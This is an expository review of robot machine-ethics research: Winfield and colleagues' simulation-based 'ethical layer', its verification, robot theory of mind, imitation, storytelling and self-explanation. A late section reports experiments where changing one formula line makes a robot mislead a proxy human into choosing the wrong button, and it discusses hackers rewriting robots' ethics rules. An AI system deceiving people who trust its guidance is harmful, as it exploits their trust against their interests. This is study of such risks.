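Vanderelst and Winfield also draw on psychology to argue that a robot needs to consider only a few options. They cite a study in which people seemed to weigh only two or three strategies at a time. But they attribute this limit to factors such as working memory, and a limit on how many options people can consider isn't evidence that a few are enough.

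Dennis and Fisher also point out that ethics was already implicit in the NAO's ordinary controller, which proposed the options, including three points on the human's path. A programmer had decided in advance that blocking people was worth trying. The layer could choose where to block, but it could not propose a different kind of action, such as shouting a warning.

The robot still used logic. It predicted what would happen by simulation, but evaluated the results with a desirability rule, an if-then statement that encoded Asimov's priorities. Vanderelst and Winfield first call their approach an alternative to logic and then, more cautiously and correctly, an additional method.

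### The human model and the choice of rules

Vanderelst and Winfield expect the model of the human to be perhaps the hardest part of the layer. In their own model, they assumed that the human walks straight to its goal, is safer further from the danger, stops within half a metre of the robot, and likes the robot to follow its orders. They suggest a realistic model could also predict emotions.

They reply that the model need only be as complex as the robot and its job. A shopping assistant needs to predict when a customer would welcome an approach, and a nursing robot needs to estimate whether a patient is comfortable while it lifts her. Researchers have built both. This is reasonable for narrow jobs, but it gives up some of the original appeal of internal models, which was that they would cope with situations nobody had listed in advance.

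Some harms are hard to simulate. Dennis and Fisher argue that simulation can't establish risks to a person's free will. They give the example of a home-support robot whose owner smokes. The robot might check that the owner knows the dangers, but should then leave the owner alone. Winfield's group tried a small step towards letting people accept known risks. In some experiments the ethical robot called out "danger!", and if the proxy human answered "ok, understood", the robot reclassified the proxy from irresponsible to responsible and let it walk on.

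Vanderelst and Winfield leave open who should choose the rules. They give Asimov's laws no special status and doubt that the laws suit many practical uses, if any. In the preprint, they propose specialised ethics for each kind of machine, because it is easier to define a good driver than a good person. Their example is a robot that keeps reminding a patient to take her medicine only while the predicted benefit of taking it, or the predicted harm of refusing, is above a threshold. This example suits the layer's scoring, but it does not need a simulator because a health worker or a database would supply the predictions.

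### Is a programmed robot ethical?

Winfield's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015) explains the four kinds of ethical agent distinguished by the philosopher James Moor. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose use has ethical consequences, such as a kitchen knife. An implicit ethical agent is designed to avoid harm, like the blunt plastic knife in an airline meal. An explicit ethical agent reasons about ethics. A full ethical agent makes moral judgements and can justify them, and the only known examples are adult humans of sound mind.

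Winfield puts his robots in the third group because they predict the consequences of their actions and use ethical rules to choose which action to take. He also calls the robot an "ethical zombie". *How to build an ethical robot* (Hutt, 2016) quotes him as saying that it behaves ethically "not because it chooses to but because it's programmed to do so".

When the electronics magazine Elektor suggested to Winfield that following programmed rules isn't ethics, he replied, "Being programmed to behave ethically does not mean you are not ethical." The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper gave him qualified support. She argued that consequences matter to some extent in any plausible moral theory, so the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, even if it can't tell what is right all things considered. The cognitive scientist Ron Chrisley is more wary of calling robots ethical. According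 to the summary of his talk in Stanford HAI's *Against Ethical Robots*, he rejects the "inflationary view" that AI needs new ethical principles because AI systems are themselves moral agents.

Whether the NAO was an explicitly ethical robot depends largely on the definition. Vanderelst and Winfield define such a robot as one that can "both choose and justify" actions that prevent harm. In the preprint, they propose a module to turn the layer's evaluations into explanations for users, but they didn't build it. By their own definition, the NAO met only half the requirement, because it could choose such actions but not justify them.

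### Putting the logic back

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, including Winfield, redesigned the layer in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019) to deal with several of these problems. They kept the simulator but dropped the single desirability score, because it was hard for people to understand and hard to verify.

The new layer compares options one law at a time. It first compares how close each option leaves the human to danger, then how well it carries out an order, and then how close it leaves the robot to danger. Each measure has a threshold, and if two options are both good enough on a measure, the layer treats them as equal and moves on to the next. Unlike in the 2017 formula, obedience can't outweigh a human's safety, because the layer never adds the two together.

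They also added a planner inside the layer, which proposes three points where the robot could block the human's way if every option from the ordinary controller would leave the human too close to danger. This answers the complaint that ethical decisions were hidden in the controller, although the programmers still chose blocking as the remedy. An "ethical black box", modelled on aircraft flight recorders, logs the options, their measurements and the reasons for each choice.

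Bremner and colleagues repeated the four NAO experiments and reported one representative trial of each. The robot behaved as intended in all four. The reality gap was visible in the rescues, where the robot misjudged walking times and reached the human from the side. It still stopped the human because it kept replanning. In a fifth experiment, they added a rule that favours arriving early when the human is still far from danger. The robot then got onto the human's path in time, though much closer to the danger.

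Bremner and colleagues then used model checking to test whether the layer's choices always follow the order of Asimov's laws, given its predictions. Each check took under a minute with two options, but with three they gave up after a week. They succeeded only after assuming that if one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. Each check then took between 64 and 76 hours and covered 1.7 million states. They consider three options sufficient because the planner adds three at a time, but the robot compared five in the rescue trials.

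*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) uses this kind of robot to argue that, in general, engineers can verify that a machine picks the "least worst" option when an ethical theory ranks the options. Researchers are still working on separate ethical layers and formal methods. GSSI Robotics' *Enforcing Ethics at Runtime in Autonomous Systems* describes a separate subsystem that enforces SLEEC rules on a simulated humanoid care robot in a rehabilitation centre. In January 2026, Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues (2026) held a workshop in Singapore to bring together formal methods and approaches in which ethical behaviour is supposed to emerge without a full set of written rules. Dennis and Fisher were among the organisers.

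## Imitation, storytelling and misuse: modelling other agents

The e-pucks and NAOs avoided danger, or kept others out of it, by predicting where another robot would go. In his 2018 paper on theory of mind, Winfield claims that this ability gives the robots the beginnings of an artificial theory of mind. Many psychologists' definitions of theory of mind require an understanding that others have beliefs and desires, but Winfield chose a looser one, the ability to explain and predict one's own actions and those of other intelligent agents. An anti-aircraft gun that aims ahead of its target would also fit the prediction half of this definition, so whether the robots have the beginnings of a theory of mind depends largely on how they make their predictions.

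### Two ways to predict someone else

Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of how people predict what others will do. According to theory theory, people apply innate or learned rules about behaviour, such as "thirsty people look for a drink". According to simulation theory, they put themselves in the other person's place and use their own mind as the model. For example, to guess what a friend will do after missing a train, you imagine missing it yourself.

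A robot with a consequence engine could model another robot either way. Its simulator can move the other robot by a simple rule, such as the straight-line model. Or the robot can run its whole engine from the other robot's position, as if the other robot were itself. Winfield sorts the experiments as follows.

| Experiment | How the robot models others | Tested on robots? |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | By rule | Yes |
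| Pedestrian | By rule | Yes |
| Ethical robots | By rule | Yes |
| Imitation of goals | By simulation, as if they were itself | Yes |
| Storytelling | By simulation, as if they were itself | No |

The corridor robot is a borderline case of modelling other agents, because its engine ran a copy of the program that drove the other robots. Winfield still offers his design as a computational model of simulation theory, but his claim about modelling others rests on one tested experiment.

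Winfield concedes that the robots don't "know about minds", and arguably don't know about anything. He also concedes that they have no emotions and no model of anyone else's, and that they would fail the tests David Premack and Guy Woodruff used in 1978 to study whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. He says that nobody planned the robot experiments as studies of theory of mind, and that he and his colleagues noticed the connection only afterwards. As a result, most of the experiments include no task that a robot would fail for lack of a theory of mind.

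Winfield suggests that the pedestrian experiment "arguably" demonstrates false beliefs, but it does so only in the loose sense that each robot wrongly expected the other to go straight on. Children pass a false-belief test by understanding that somebody else is mistaken. To do the same, one e-puck would have had to predict the other's wrong prediction and allow for it, which neither did.

### Working out what another robot meant to do

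The imitation experiment is much better evidence. Copying a robot's movements is fairly simple, but working out which of them mattered is hard. From about the age of two, children can imitate the goal of an action as well as the action itself, which psychologists call rational imitation.

Vanderelst and Winfield had one robot watch another drive to a goal and then imitate it. They used three conditions:

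- Direct path. The demonstrator drove straight to the goal, and the watcher then did the same.
- Needless detour. The demonstrator went around an obstacle although the direct way was open. The watcher made the detour too.
- Forced detour. The obstacle blocked the demonstrator's direct way, so it had to go around. The watcher skipped the detour and drove straight to the goal.

For each goal that might explain the demonstrator's movements, the watcher uses its internal model to simulate other ways the demonstrator could have reached it, and compares these with what it saw. Suppose the demonstrator drives 1.5 m to reach a point 1 m away. If the simulated robot can drive straight there, the watcher treats the detour as a goal in its own right. If the simulated robot hits an obstacle on the direct route, 1.5 m may be the shortest way there, which would explain the detour.

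The two detours make this a good test, because a robot that copied every movement would have copied the forced detour too, and one that copied only the end point would have left out the needless one. The watcher got both right, in three runs of each condition. A straight-line model couldn't have done this, because it predicts where a robot will go next but can't represent what else the robot might have done.

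The method assumes that the demonstrator takes the shortest route unless it has another goal, and that the watching robot can see every obstacle. If a person steps around a puddle that the robot's camera has missed, the robot will infer that she wanted to visit the pavement beside it. The same reality gap that led to a wrong position in the corridor leads here to a wrong inference about intention.

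The two robots were also of the same kind, which makes it easier for one to use its model of itself to represent the other. Winfield accepts that people differ from robots, but cites the roboticists Jesse Gray and Cynthia Breazeal, who argue that both have bodies that sense and act on the same physical world. A robot could therefore model a person as it models itself, at the basic level of actions and their consequences. That may be enough to predict how a person will walk around a wall, but people also take detours for other reasons, such as to avoid a neighbour or pass a bakery.

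### Copybots and Storybots

Robots in the Bristol laboratory imitated one another before they had internal models. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2021) describes the "Copybots", which Winfield's group based on a thought experiment by the psychologist Susan Blackmore. The Copybots were e-puck robots that watched each other's "dances" through their own cameras and repeated them. Mehmet Erbas did most of the experimental work.

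The robots copied each other's dances imperfectly, as the experimenters intended, because errors let the dances evolve. In one run, a copying error turned a triangle with 15 cm sides into an angular figure of eight. Robots then copied the new dance accurately twice, and it became the most common in their memories. In another run, four robots each remembered only their last five dances, and 12 of the 20 dances in memory at the end were close relatives descended from a single triangle. Robots with limited memory settled on fewer, more lasting types of dance than robots with no memory or unlimited memory, so forgetting may help traditions form. But the Copybots had no internal model and copied movements without working out what the movements were for.

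Winfield's next idea was to have robots learn from one another through stories. He credits it to the psychologist Richard Gregory, who told him he would be onto something when his robots started telling each other stories. Winfield (2012) already proposed an experiment in *when robots start telling each other stories*.

The mechanism needs little that is new. A consequence engine already produces short sequences of events, such as turning left and hitting a wall, and normally discards them. The first robot would instead put one into words and speak it: "If I had turned left I would have collided with a wall." The second robot would recognise the words, convert them back into an action and run that action in its own simulator, in place of one proposed by its own controller. Winfield calls this imagining the story. The story is fiction if the first robot never carried out the action and history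 if it did.

Winfield and Blackmore added in 2021 that each "Storybot" would have a long-term memory for events, actions and stories. It could pick a story to retell at random, choose the one its simulator rated most dangerous, or favour stories from a robot whose stories others often repeated. When two robots met, each would start a timer of random length, and the one whose timer ran out first would speak. Winfield and Blackmore expect the stories to change, as the dances did, because robots will mishear them.

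Storytelling between robots was a thought experiment in 2018, and it seems to have remained one. The abstract of Winfield's *When robots tell each other stories* includes the words "If it could be built". In Scientific American's *How to Make a Robot Use Theory of Mind*, published that year, he said he was "very excited" about a test in which one robot would announce an action and another would simulate it. In Nautilus' *Robots Show Us Who We Are*, he said there would have been some results if the pandemic had not closed the laboratory for about a year. Winfield (2024), in *Towards robots with common sense*, still calls the storytelling "current work". The Copybots are real, but their main results date from 2011 to 2014, and there appear to be no published results from Storybots.

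### Could the robot explain itself?

Stories might help explain robots to people. Winfield gives the example of an elderly woman with a care robot. The robot will probably have a model of her, but she has no model of the robot, or a wrong one. When it does something that makes no sense to her, she trusts it less. He suggests she should be able to ask it two kinds of question.

The first question is "why did you just do that?" The robot would retrieve its latest action from memory, run it again in the simulator and describe the result, perhaps as "I turned left because I didn't want to bump into you." The second is "what would you do if I fell down?" The robot would have to set up its simulation with the woman on the floor. It would then run its possible actions as usual and describe the one it would choose, so in the storytelling scheme it listens first and then narrates.

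The engines Winfield's group built couldn't answer either question. They kept no record of past choices, so the reason for each action was lost. The second question is harder because a simulator that moves people in straight lines can't represent a fall, and a robot can't say it would call an ambulance unless calling one is on its list of actions.

One advantage of such an explanation, though, is that it should match the robot's actual reasons, because it would come from the same simulation that selected the action. Henny Admoni, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who wasn't involved in the work, told Scientific American that a system like Winfield's can generate an explanation of why it did something.

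Research on explanation often doesn't check that match. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) judged eight studies of theory of mind between people and robots by seven standards for explanations from AI systems. Bauer and colleagues counted the standards for brevity and plausibility as met if a study had evaluated people's responses, and all eight had. None examined whether the explanations reflected the robot's internal reasoning, so a robot could have done well in these studies by telling a convincing story unrelated to its behaviour. Winfield's proposal would tie the explanation to the robot's reasoning, but nobody has tried it with people.

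*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a working robot, a wheelchair with a robotic arm, that answers a narrower kind of question. The user can ask, "Why can you not grasp the apple?" A language model then searches the robot's list of known objects, its record of what it can currently see, and its list of possible and blocked actions. If a blocked action matches the question, the robot names the missing condition. For example, it might answer that it can't open a drawer because its record shows the drawer as already open. The user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the system corrects the record.

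This system explains what stops the robot now, but does not simulate what the robot would do in an emergency. Its language model handles free speech, which Winfield's scheme left to simple speech recognition. Users can also correct the robot, while Winfield's scheme has no step in which the woman does so. However, a user who is wrong about the drawer would make the robot wrong too.

### One changed line of code

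A robot that can predict how people will respond to it can also mislead them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) imagine a woman playing a shell game against a swindler, with a ball hidden under one of the cups. Her robot assistant, Walter, has X-ray vision and points to the right cup.

They staged a version with two NAOs, one acting as the assistant and the other as a proxy human. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, and only the assistant knew which was correct. The proxy human set off towards one of them. About once a second, the assistant's Ethical Layer compared five actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. It predicted the proxy human's destination from its direction of movement, and assumed that the proxy human would go wherever the assistant pointed.

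The layer used the same safety value, I, as in the earlier NAO experiments, but measured distance from the incorrect button instead of from a dangerous table. The experimenters then changed the one line that turns the values into a desirability score, D:

Ethical: D = I(human)

Competitive: D = I(robot)

Aggressive: D = −I(human)

| Version | Human heads for correct button | Human heads for incorrect button |
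|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Robot does nothing; human wins | Robot points to the correct button; human switches and wins |
| Competitive | Robot takes the correct button and blocks the human | Robot takes the correct button; human loses |
| Aggressive | Robot points to the incorrect button; human switches and loses | Robot does nothing; human loses |

Vanderelst and Winfield ran each of the six combinations only three times, but they call the result "hardly surprising", and it follows almost directly from the formulas. The experiment doesn't measure how easily a robot could fool a person, because the proxy human was programmed to follow the pointing every time.

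### Is the ethical rule the danger?

Vanderelst and Winfield attribute the danger to the abilities an ethical robot needs, which someone can always use for other purposes. The aggressive robot supports this, since it does harm by predicting that the human will trust it. The competitive robot is weaker evidence, because its score doesn't include the human at all, and any robot that knew the correct button could walk to it without predicting anyone's behaviour.

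Leaving out the ethics would not remove the danger either. The corridor robot had no ethical rule, only a penalty for actions that would bring it too close to another robot. If someone turned that penalty into a bonus, the robot would chase other robots instead of avoiding them. A driverless car has to predict what pedestrians will do whether or not it has ethical rules. So the danger comes mainly from combining good predictions with a goal that somebody can change, and any capable robot among people will have both.

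They answer that hackers can also attack robots without explicit ethics, but that such robots are much harder to turn into weapons. An explicitly ethical robot concentrates control of its behaviour in a few rules, which in their view makes it "uniquely vulnerable". Their nightmare scenario is a hacker changing the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars.

This is partly right, because one number that decides everything is a convenient target, but "uniquely" is too strong. The corridor robot's penalty is just as compact, and an attacker who can rewrite a car's ethics can perhaps rewrite its steering too. A small set of rules is also easier to guard and check, which was one of Vanderelst and Winfield's reasons for a separate layer. How much the layer is allowed to do matters more. The shell-game layer could propose pointing and then impose it. A corrupted layer that could only block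 the ordinary controller's actions might still do harm, but it couldn't make the robot point to the wrong cup unless the controller had already proposed it.

Hacking is one of three risks they describe, each with its own safeguards:

- A manufacturer might build in subtly unethical behaviour for profit, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. No technical fix would prevent this, but fear for its reputation might, along with standards such as BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots.
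- A user or a support engineer might choose bad ethics settings, by mistake or on purpose. The remedy is to have no adjustable settings.
- Hackers might change the rules. Manufacturers could encrypt them, or have the robot verify them with a secure server. A determined hacker could still steal the keys.

If verification failed, the robot would keep running with its ethics switched off. This makes sense only if the robot is acceptably safe without them, and an attacker could disable them by cutting the connection. In an earlier preprint, also titled *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had proposed disabling the whole robot, which is safer for a shopping assistant than for a car on a motorway.

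The preprint reports the same three experiments but still advocates ethical robots, provided that governance and legislation prevent their misuse. By 2018 the conclusion was that, "even with strong ethical governance", the risks raise "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into real-world safety-critical robots. The main addition was the argument about hacking, so the stronger conclusion depends on that argument and not on new experiments.

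### Winfield's position since then

In a 2016 video for the World Economic Forum, Winfield asked whether people are morally compelled to build even minimally ethical robots if they can. The 2018 paper considers the same question and rejects a simple yes. His keynote at Cranfield University in June 2025 was about how to make an ethical robot "and why we probably shouldn't". There he distinguished machine ethics (ethics for robots) from robot ethics (ethics for the humans responsible for them). He called robot ethics "a much more pressing concern" because companies are quickly developing driverless cars, assisted-living robots and smart toys.

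His public work has followed that priority. Later the same month, in his talk *AI and why we should all be worried* at a science café in Swindon, Winfield (2025) joked that a robot and AI ethicist's job is to worry, then listed human rights, bias, transparency and sustainability among his concerns. His March 2026 appearance on the Robot Talk podcast was, according to Robohub, about new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics.

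None of this means Winfield has to give up on robots with a theory of mind, because he wants them mainly for science. "I'm not really all that interested in robots for their real world utility," he told Nautilus. He described a robot as a microscope for studying intelligence, evolution, life and culture, and a robot can serve that purpose without leaving the laboratory.
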